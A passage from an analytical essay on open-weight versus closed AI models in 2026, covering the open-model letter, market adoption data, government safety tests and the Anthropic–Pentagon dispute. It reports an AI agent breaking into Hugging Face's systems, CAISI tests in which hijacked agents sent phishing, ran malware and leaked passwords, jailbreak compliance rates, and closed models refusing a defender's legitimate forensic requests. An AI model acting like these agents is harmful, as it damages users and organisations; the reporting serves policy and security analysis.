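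Before the letter appeared, the heads of Microsoft and Palantir had publicly argued that open models running in customers' own data centres would help control costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Palantir also had a commercial interest in open models. *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the letter, reports that the company had expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies.

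Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain, since both companies depend on selling access to closed models. But both also publish smaller open-weight models, and the letter's requests would not have forced them to open their best ones, so they may have given up little by signing. Their signatures left Anthropic, as Axios put it, alone in defending a business model that all three companies share.

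Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July in a post Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He proposed three narrower measures: keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Cui Bono* points out that the first two would protect the money Anthropic has spent on training. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American developers from competition but said this had never been his goal. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives do little to show who is right.

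### Who holds which power

Whoever has a copy of the weights has most of the power over that copy. The table compares a closed model with an open-weight model that users run themselves.

| Who can | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect it | The developer and any outsiders it admits; customers can test only the answers | Anyone with enough skill and computing power, though the training data usually stays secret |
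| Change its values | The developer; customers can adjust behaviour within its rules | Anyone with a copy |
| Watch its use | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model for it | Whoever runs a particular copy; nobody sees them all |
| Withdraw it | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Nobody, once people have saved copies |
| Repair it | The developer, for every customer at once | Anyone, for their own copy; the developer can publish a new version, but users decide whether to install it |
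| Answer for harm | One identifiable company, though its contract may limit what it owes | The developer, whoever altered the model and whoever put it to use, in shares that are often unclear |

Many businesses fall between the two columns because they rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can monitor their requests and cut off their access, much as a closed developer can. But a customer that loses its account can use the same model through another host or run it in-house, which a closed developer's customer cannot do.

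In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A firm loses revenue through exit but doesn't learn what went wrong. Voice is more informative, but a firm can ignore it if it knows that the customer has nowhere else to go.

A closed developer's customers can complain or leave, but if they leave, they can only choose among sets of rules that other companies have written. A clinic might like one developer's strict rules on medical advice and another's promise not to store patients' messages. If no firm offers both, the clinic has to give one up. Hirschman noticed that firms with similar faults can trade unhappy customers, each gaining some as it loses others, so none is under much pressure to improve. This could easily happen with AI assistants if their developers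 all skipped the same precaution.

Users of open weights can leave the developer and keep the model. They can also write their own code of conduct for the model, through instructions or further training, and nobody can later change it without their consent. The clinic could have both of its rules, and a business with unusual political or religious values could have rules that no large developer would provide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts this among the advantages of open models because people want models to produce different things.

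People with worse aims have the same freedom. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, remarks that two developers could take the same open model and one could build a scam-call operation while the other built a nurse-advice line. He was defending the letter, which Mozilla signed. Users who would suffer from the model's mistakes have good reason to write careful rules, but users whose victims are other people may prefer no rules. Open weights therefore give buyers who care about safety more choice without making them any more likely to consider outsiders.

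Open weights may also weaken the developer's commercial reason to invest in safety. Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 per cent of the money. If a company earns nothing when somebody runs its model, it loses no income when that person stops. It may still care about its reputation or sell a hosted version, but its income depends less on satisfying users than a closed developer's does.

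Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so a company stops hearing the best-informed complaints. If security-minded businesses move to models they run themselves, closed developers will hear less from the customers best able to notice their failings.

### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

The signatories claimed that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". They argued that more people can look for flaws in an open-weight model and develop safeguards for it, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, made a similar point in a talk reported in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. He was responding to Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, who had said that open weights carry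 "more risk by definition". Gilbert said that everyone can see the weaknesses of an open model, which allows people to fix them.

Security specialists have long distrusted "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Their view rested mostly on experience until *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) presented a game-theoretic model of the practice. In the model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Honest hackers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, while criminals exploit or sell them. Criminals usually gain more from a flaw than honest hackers do. Closed systems are harder to examine, so they mainly attract hackers who expect a large reward, and these are disproportionately criminals.

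In an example with invented figures, two equally skilled hackers each choose whether to examine an open system or a closed one. Each is as likely to be a criminal as an honest researcher, and neither knows which the other is. Each system has a flaw that anyone who examines the system will find, and if both hackers examine the same system, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. Being first is worth 10 to a researcher and 100 to a criminal. Examining the open system is free, and examining the closed one costs 20.

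Researchers always choose the open system because they will not spend 20 searching the closed one to gain 10. Criminals can search the open system for free but face less competition in the closed one, and in equilibrium they choose the closed system 60 per cent of the time. A criminal is then the first to find the closed system's flaw in 51 per cent of cases, and nobody looks in the other 49 per cent. In the open system, a researcher finds the flaw first in 65 per cent of cases and a criminal in 26 per cent.

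Secrecy can still work if the system is hard enough to examine and few people are trying. If examining the closed system cost 60, neither of these two hackers would examine it, and only the open system would be at risk. But a third hacker would crowd the open system enough to make the closed one worth examining again for a criminal. Park and Park prove that once there are enough hackers, a criminal is more likely to find the flaw first in any closed system than in any open one, even if some systems are more valuable targets. They estimate that the number of hackers required is realistic.

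It is less clear how much of this applies to AI models. The result requires that at least some honest researchers can examine an open system for free, and Park and Park say it does not automatically hold if everyone has to pay even a little. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes expensive hardware. Besides publication, "openness" in their paper includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for what they find, both of which a closed developer can do without releasing its weights.

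More importantly, the model assumes that somebody repairs a flaw after an honest researcher reports it. Flaws in ordinary software often are repaired, but slowly, and AI is making the delay more dangerous. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. With open weights, some copies are never repaired, because an honest business may install the corrected version but a person who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old one.

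Park and Park study attacks on a system, while much of the worry about open weights is that people will use the system to attack someone else. Their result is a good reason to doubt a closed developer's claim that secrecy makes its product secure, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a capable model is safe to publish, which is the issue Amodei raises. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that the opposite could happen in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take at least several years.

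### What Hugging Face needed in July

A week before the letter, Hugging Face gave supporters of openness their best example. An AI agent had broken into its systems, and its staff had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it first tried leading closed models through their APIs. These requests included real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

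Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it on the company's network, so the open model would have had an advantage even if the closed models had not refused the requests.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* also quotes an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who thought that developers should keep their safeguards but give trusted defenders access to abilities that other customers do not have. By 21 July, OpenAI, whose technology had powered the intruding agent, had done something similar by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

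The company's own report is more cautious than Delangue's statement. It says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A trusted access programme would meet part of this need, but only for defenders that had applied before the attack. Small organisations are less likely to have applied or to own the hardware for a large open model.

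Delangue had said that systems which stop one attack could fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Hugging Face has expert staff and plenty of computing power, so it could use an open model within days, while most organisations that criminals attack could not.

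In Hirschman's terms, Hugging Face used both exit and voice. It moved to another model and told the providers why, and one of them responded within a week. Few customers could expect the same treatment, because Hugging Face is well known in the industry and OpenAI had an obvious reason to help a company that its own agent had attacked.

### Dependence on one provider

The signatories also objected to "single points of failure". If most advanced AI comes from a few closed developers, a fault, a theft or a political decision at one of them affects everyone who relies on that developer.

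The White House had identified a security weakness in Anthropic's models that summer, and Anthropic had disputed how serious it was. Axios reports that the disagreement led to export controls that forced two of the company's models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks. Customers could not have prevented this by choosing more carefully among Anthropic's products. A business running open weights on its own machines could have kept working. The Cato Institute adds that a government can interfere with people's access to information more easily if it only has to pressure a few providers.

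Someone worried about dangerous models could draw the opposite conclusion from this episode. If the weakness was as serious as the White House believed, it was useful that someone could switch the models off, which nobody could have done with Kimi K3. A single point of control is a safeguard against a dangerous model, but it becomes a liability when the person in charge makes a mistake or abuses the position. Buyers will mostly notice the liability, because an outage stops their work, while the benefit of the safeguard is spread across people who may never know they were at risk.

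Open weights do not entirely remove dependence on a supplier. Krikorian argues that power is moving from the model to the "harness", the software around it that controls what the model can access, remember and do. If a company runs an open model inside a closed harness, its stored data and working habits could still tie it to one supplier. He therefore advises developers to store accumulated data in portable formats and keep a second model ready for use. Keeping a second model ready also helps customers of closed developers, because they can credibly threaten to leave only if they have an alternative.

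### What the developer's control achieves

The case for control is that a closed developer monitoring its model can spot somebody asking for help with an attack, close the account, and then train the model to resist whatever trick had worked. If the weights are published, people can remove the developer's safeguards.

Krikorian makes the good counterargument that a developer can only revoke its customers' access, because that power comes from its contract with them. The attackers whom Amodei fears, he writes, "were never customers". Most of the developers that publish the strongest open weights are outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. On this view, requiring American developers to keep their models closed would mainly restrict people who obey the law.

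But some attackers are customers of closed developers. CNA notes that in recent AI-assisted break-ins, attackers got models to help by posing as legitimate defenders, and this is partly why developers hesitate to relax their safeguards. Criminals, like other customers, choose closed models because they are usually the best. An attacker who loses access can switch to an open model, but for now that model will be somewhat less capable, so revoking access limits what some attackers can do without stopping them.

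Monitoring also requires honest customers to send confidential material through the developer's systems. *Cui Bono* describes a complaint by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that businesses which send their data to the leading labs are helping to train a competitor. Karp sells an alternative, but Hugging Face had the same concern about its own credentials. Central updates can correct a dangerous fault overnight, but they can also change or remove behaviour that customers rely on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists private hosting and a dependable base among the benefits of open weights.

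Amodei agrees with Krikorian about bans. He writes that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who want to misuse them. He would rather test every capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, exempt less capable models, and use the results to judge whether open weights add danger. He concedes that this would work only if other countries, including China, took part. In August he called it a false choice to say that society must either regulate AI and risk concentrating power or distribute AI widely through open models (Fortune, 2026).

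Such a rule would formally treat open and closed developers alike, but it would probably restrict open developers more. Suppose a test finds that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A closed developer might add monitoring, block the riskiest requests and still sell the model. A developer of open weights could not count on any of those measures after release, so it would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the model private. Supporters of openness might call this an indirect ban on open weights. Amodei could fairly reply that the difference comes from the products, since a developer can still control a closed model after release but not an open one.

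Much therefore depends on whether a developer can build protection that survives publication. O'Brien and colleagues made some progress in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, so that the model never learned the material. Their filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge far better than models with earlier kinds of safeguard, and lost no measurable ability in other subjects. But they could still use such knowledge if somebody supplied it. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

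Filtering probably suits biology better than computer security. Instructions for handling a dangerous virus are specialised, and a useful assistant can do without them, whereas a model that is good at finding flaws in software has mostly learned this from ordinary programming. Amodei also describes research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules as promising. If either method works on large models, the choice between open and closed will matter less for safety, because a developer could publish a model that lacks the most dangerous knowledge.

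### How long control delays access

A closed developer can keep a capability from the public only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. Several groups have tried to measure this delay by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open models do now.

Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The four-month gap amounts to 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. AISI's own tests found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now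 match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

These estimates are close enough to be useful, but they do not establish a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly. All of them depend on benchmarks, which may make an open model look closer to the leaders than it is in practice. Policy could also change the gap. Amodei believes that distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders, and that they could not build more powerful models than the US without American chips. If he is right, his first two measures would widen the gap without restricting open weights.

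For now, keeping a model closed keeps its abilities out of open models for roughly four to seven months. The value of this delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A software company can find and repair many flaws in half a year, particularly if it gets early access to the new model, but a hospital running old equipment may not install the repairs. AISI warns that the shrinking gap between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

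In biology the delay looks much too short, since Amodei himself expects preparing a defence to take years. A few cautious developers could keep their models closed and still achieve little if another developer published an equally dangerous one six months later. Their customers' loyalty could not prevent this, because the people using the open model would not be buying from the cautious firms.

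## Businesses moving to open-weight models, and what they weighed

In the summer of 2025, businesses that built on AI models mostly paid for closed ones, even when a cheaper open-weight model scored better on the usual tests. A year later, many had moved a large part of their work to open-weight models. The change gives some evidence of how much business customers value a closed developer's advantages, and of whether safety is one of them.

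### Why closed models dominated in 2025

The best data from before the change come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one account. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tracks its traffic from May to September 2025, measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that models read and write and that providers charge for.

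Closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens and about 96 per cent of the revenue. Open models cost 84 per cent less per token on average, and their scores on a set of very hard science questions were about 90 per cent of those of closed models. Their small share of revenue is mostly due to their lower price, because a fifth of the tokens at about a sixth of the price comes to roughly 4 per cent of the revenue.

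Open models were cheap because many companies competed to sell access to the same ones. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Some customers paid more for a model that scored worse on benchmarks. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B answered 75 per cent of the science questions correctly, against 67 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and was also better at coding. It cost 18 cents per million tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue calculate that if all such customers had switched to the higher-scoring, cheaper open model, average prices would have fallen by about 70 per cent. They add that customers could have made part of this saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

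Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why some businesses didn't switch to open-weight models, but had no data to test them. A team that has spent months tailoring its prompts to one model has to repeat the work for another, even on OpenRouter, which otherwise makes switching easy. A large provider also offers a contract and somebody to hold responsible when things go wrong. Managers may prefer a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for choosing it. Some had probably not noticed the cheaper models because the market moves so fast.

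*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle's (2025) summary for the Linux Foundation, adds "perceived safety" to these reasons. Nagle thinks many organisations feel safer with an established provider than the evidence justifies. The paper he summarises, however, allows that benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in daily use, including safety, and that closed models may really be better on those.

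### What changed in 2026

The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled 7 per cent of its tokens in December 2025 and 56 per cent in August 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Infostart. Most of the rise came after April, when the share was only 13 per cent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

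Among OpenRouter's American users, open models rose from 10 to 58 per cent of use in a year, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. The venture investor Tunguz found that open models had a 69 per cent share in a mid-2026 snapshot of the platform.

Rising bills explain much of the move to open-weight models. The dating app Tinder's AI spending rose from an annual rate of $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million by July. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, began sending some requests to open-weight models to avoid another tenfold increase. He said that the leading closed models were already capable enough for 90 per cent of Tinder's tasks, and that he might not need them at all if open models caught up, according to Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight*.

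The telephone company AT&T is the best-documented case. It ran 20 per cent of its AI work on open models in May and 40 per cent by early September, and its head of AI, Andy Markus, is aiming for 70 per cent within a year. Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* gave the share as about 25 per cent in August, so either the share rose very suddenly or the company measures its usage in more than one way.

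AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. It built a "smart router" that picks the cheapest adequate model for each task, and it now uses open models for all its summaries of customer-service calls. The company trained another open model further on telecoms data to help find the causes of network faults. Markus puts the saving at 80 to 90 per cent in some applications.

Other evidence suggests that adoption is still limited. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told IT Brew that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, too slowly to threaten the leading closed developers. An executive at the consultancy PwC said clients constantly asked about open models, but he did not yet see them using the models at scale. Smartsheet, a maker of work-management software, was still paying extra for closed models to launch products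 quickly, and expected to worry about costs later.

### What the gateway figures measure

Both sets of evidence can be right, because they cover different customers and count different things. People who use a gateway have chosen a tool for switching between models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter, which handles about 1 per cent of world spending on running AI models, attracts users who are more willing to try open ones. This made his 2025 finding that they mostly chose closed models more striking, but it also makes the 2026 figures a weaker guide to other customers.

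Gateway data also leave out much of the use of both closed and open models. They don't include a bank that signs a contract directly with Anthropic, or the millions of people who pay for a chatbot subscription. They also don't include companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and nobody knows how large that group is.

In August, open-weight models accounted for 56 per cent of Vercel's tokens but only 14 per cent of estimated spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) also reports this contrast. Anthropic alone received 64 per cent of spending, and its share had been at least 61 per cent every month since December. The open-weight shares imply that an open-weight token cost about 87 per cent less than a closed one, close to the difference Nagle and Yue had found a year earlier. Mozilla estimates that, worldwide, open-weight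 models do a third of the work but receive only 4 per cent of the money.

The open share of tokens can rise without any customer leaving a closed developer. Suppose a gateway handles 100 tokens in December, 93 of them from closed models. If customers keep using those 93 and add 111 open-model tokens to the original 7, the total slightly more than doubles and the open share reaches 56 per cent. Some of the growth on Vercel may well be new work, such as sorting huge numbers of documents, that would have cost too much on a closed model.

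Spending data have the opposite bias: they understate the use of open models. If a company moves 40 per cent of its tokens from closed models to open ones that charge 84 per cent less per token, a $100 bill falls to $66.40. Open models account for only $6.40 of that, or less than 10 per cent of the company's AI spending. If the company ran them on hardware it already owned, they might not show up as AI spending at all.

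Routine, high-volume work seems to have moved quickly to open-weight models at cost-conscious companies, while closed developers seem to have kept most of the revenue. Customers still pay a great deal for more capable models. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, yet two days after it reached Vercel's gateway in September, it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models.

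### The safety that buyers feel

Cost was the main reason businesses gave for moving, but they also cited control of their data. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat tool on open-weight models and never puts its customers' data into an outside closed model. SmartBear, a software company, saw open weights as a way to avoid the risk that an AI lab would launch a competing product. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said interest was strongest among firms in heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, which need to keep data on their own premises, and among firms with enough traffic to care about the cost of each request.

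Confusion about where data goes probably discouraged some businesses from using open-weight models. In ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*, a security executive compares using DeepSeek to "printing out and handing over your confidential information". That worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to the company, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a copy of the model on the customer's own servers. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents would intercept their queries even if they ran the model on their own servers.

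A second concern was dependence on a supplier. Markus said he was trying several models, including Chinese ones, so that AT&T would not become "beholden to any one solution". Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were offline for weeks that summer, which gave other customers reason to share his concern. A company can avoid this risk by hosting its own model, but it then needs staff to run it.

Security was the most common argument for closed models. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security warns that an attacker can put malicious code in an online collection of models, and a hurried engineer may download it without checking.

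All of these harms fall on the buyer, so a company has a selfish reason to compare models on them. But these executives said little to reporters about resistance to misuse, meaning how firmly a model refuses to help somebody attack a hospital or make a weapon, and Nagle and Yue's ten explanations do not include it. AT&T gains very little from a model that refuses to help its staff make a weapon, because almost none of them want to.

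The two kinds of safety overlap when a business lets the public use a model. If strangers can trick a shop's chatbot into writing abuse or instructions for a crime, the shop will be embarrassed and may face legal claims. This is a much smaller worry for a tool that only employees use.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Many of the most popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several of them. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models, three of them closed and the fourth OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

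Some of the tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent obey them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulated workplace, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away their users' passwords.

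Other tests covered jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The Commerce Secretary presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the test's sponsor had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason, and CAISI later published more favourable results about other Chinese models.

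CAISI's findings also cast doubt on some of the bargains that Nagle and Yue identified. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 were among the few open models that beat popular closed ones on both price and benchmarks, but a business that connected one of them to its email could have taken on a serious risk that those benchmarks did not measure. Nagle, who is also an economic adviser to the Linux Foundation, writes that teams wrongly assume open models to be "less safe", but for DeepSeek's models in 2025 the assumption was correct on both hijacking and jailbreaking. CAISI did not publish its findings until September 30, so customers who had avoided DeepSeek that summer were relying on their own tests or guessing.

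By the following summer an open-weight model had done much better on the first problem. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that testers downloaded the model, ran it on CAISI's own servers and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, none of which succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for more rounds than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

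GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser flaws, where the request did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI notes that these results understate how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

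This is roughly what we would expect if business customers were the main influence on Z.ai. They suffer when an agent is easy to hijack but lose little when a model answers a stranger's question about a virus. But one model is weak evidence of such a pattern. Greater resistance to hijacking may simply come with greater ability, and Z.ai also trained its model to refuse crude requests for help with cyberattacks, though few paying customers would have asked for those refusals.

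Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a narrower test. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

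That is useful to a government worried about criminals, but a business could not use it to judge whether K3 would protect its passwords, because the institutes did not test for hijacking. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 also gave no results on hijacking or jailbreaking. So buyers had a detailed public comparison for only some models, and a favourable result for GLM-5.2 was not evidence about K3.

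CAISI tested some models' political values. When it asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions in Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English. SmartBear's Fitz Nowlan told IT Brew that political bias was unlikely to affect the technical tasks for which he was considering Chinese models. A newspaper or a school might reasonably conclude that such bias would affect its own work.

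### Did the tests affect adoption?

Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and CAISI's first report that September. A year after the report, several Chinese models were among the most used on OpenRouter. The poor results did not stop American companies from adopting Chinese models in general, but adoption might have grown faster if the results had been better. The models had also changed considerably by then, so a company that chose GLM-5.2 in 2026 was not ignoring a warning about DeepSeek R1.

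A month after its release, people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. CAISI's report came out more than a month after the model did, so it can't have caused these low downloads, and the model isn't a counterexample.

New releases have a clearer effect on adoption. Kharazian says it jumps when a new Chinese model attracts attention, and Tunguz describes the same surges on OpenRouter. The public figures are too coarse to show whether a bad safety result has ever caused a similar fall. A researcher would need weekly usage data for each model before and after a safety report, preferably separating customers who run agents on sensitive data from those who only summarise text.

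### What the closed model's advantages have to be worth

Suppose a business pays $100,000 a month for a closed service and could get the same work from an open one for 84 per cent less, the average difference in Nagle and Yue's data. The open service would cost $16,000. The business should keep the closed service only if it values the closed model's advantages at $84,000 a month or more.

The table lists invented values for the advantages that might be included in this sum. The first four concern safety, and the last is an ordinary switching cost.

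| Advantage of staying with the closed service | How the buyer might work it out | Value per month |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hijacked agents | A hijacking costs $2 million, and its monthly chance is 0.1 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent | $22,000 |
| The developer monitors and repairs the model | The salaries of the engineers who would otherwise do it | $25,000 |
| Fewer harmful or embarrassing answers | Complaints, refunds and lost customers avoided | $10,000 |
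| A contract under which the developer covers some legal claims | The price of similar insurance | $8,000 |
| No need to rebuild and retest the product | A single cost of $240,000, spread over two years | $10,000 |
| Total | | $75,000 |

This buyer puts a generous dollar value on safety and still saves $9,000 a month by switching to an open model. The case for switching is stronger if the buyer also values keeping its data in-house or not depending on one supplier. It would be stronger still if open models became harder to hijack. If the monthly chance of a hijacking fell from 1.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, the first line of the table would fall from $22,000 to $4,000.

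Whether switching is worthwhile depends largely on the size of the bill. A small firm that pays $2,000 a month would save only $1,680, which would not cover a few days of an engineer's time, so it might sensibly stay with a closed service whatever it thinks about safety. At the average prices in Nagle and Yue's data, AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day would cost about $2.5 million a month on closed models and about $300,000 on open ones. A company of that size can hire its own security team with the difference. The customers best able to judge safety are therefore often the ones with the most to gain from leaving closed services, the pattern that worried Hirschman.

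But the actual saving can differ from 84 per cent, because that figure compares prices per token and some models use many more tokens than others to finish the same job. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found an American model that matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at 35 per cent lower cost. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 mini in 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

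A buyer who could do the job with a small closed model therefore needs much less reason to choose it over an open one. If the closed service costs $100,000 and the open one saves 53 per cent, the closed model's advantages need to be worth only $53,000, and the buyer in the table would stay with it. On a task where the open model costs more, the buyer gets the closed model's safety at no extra cost.

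Closed developers seem to have understood that price matters to these businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper versions of their leading models in September. On Vercel's gateway, nine in ten teams using Anthropic's Fable 5 had reduced their use of it by August. More of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. Cheaper models help a cautious developer keep its customers, but may leave it with less money to spend on safety.

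Resistance to misuse is missing from the table because it would save this buyer almost nothing, and even a public-spirited buyer would struggle to estimate its value. When AT&T uses an open-weight model to summarise phone calls, it gives criminals nothing new, since they can download the same weights, so refusing to use the model would not directly protect anybody. But the closed developer loses a customer whose fees helped pay for its safeguards.

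## The Pentagon dispute and the users who left ChatGPT

The businesses that compared open and closed models mostly worried about harm to themselves, but in late February 2026 ordinary users reacted to a dispute over whether an AI company should limit what an army does with its models. Anthropic had refused to allow two military uses of Claude, and the US government ordered its agencies to drop the company. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. Within days, Claude was the top app in Apple's American store, and about three times as many people as usual were deleting ChatGPT. More than any other episode, this one looks like customers rewarding a developer for its code of conduct, although the figures behind it are weaker than they first appear.

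### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already an established supplier to the American military. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) recounts that in June 2024 the company claimed to be the first to put leading AI models on classified government networks. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. Military and intelligence staff reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

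The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the terms for using Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account from a court filing. By that account, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

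The company said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Better models might one day remove that objection, but they would worsen the problem with mass domestic surveillance, which the company called a violation of fundamental rights.

The Pentagon describes the restrictions more broadly. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". His underlying complaint was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

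### The government's response and OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would have the company designated a supply chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Formal notices followed in March under two laws, and they also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

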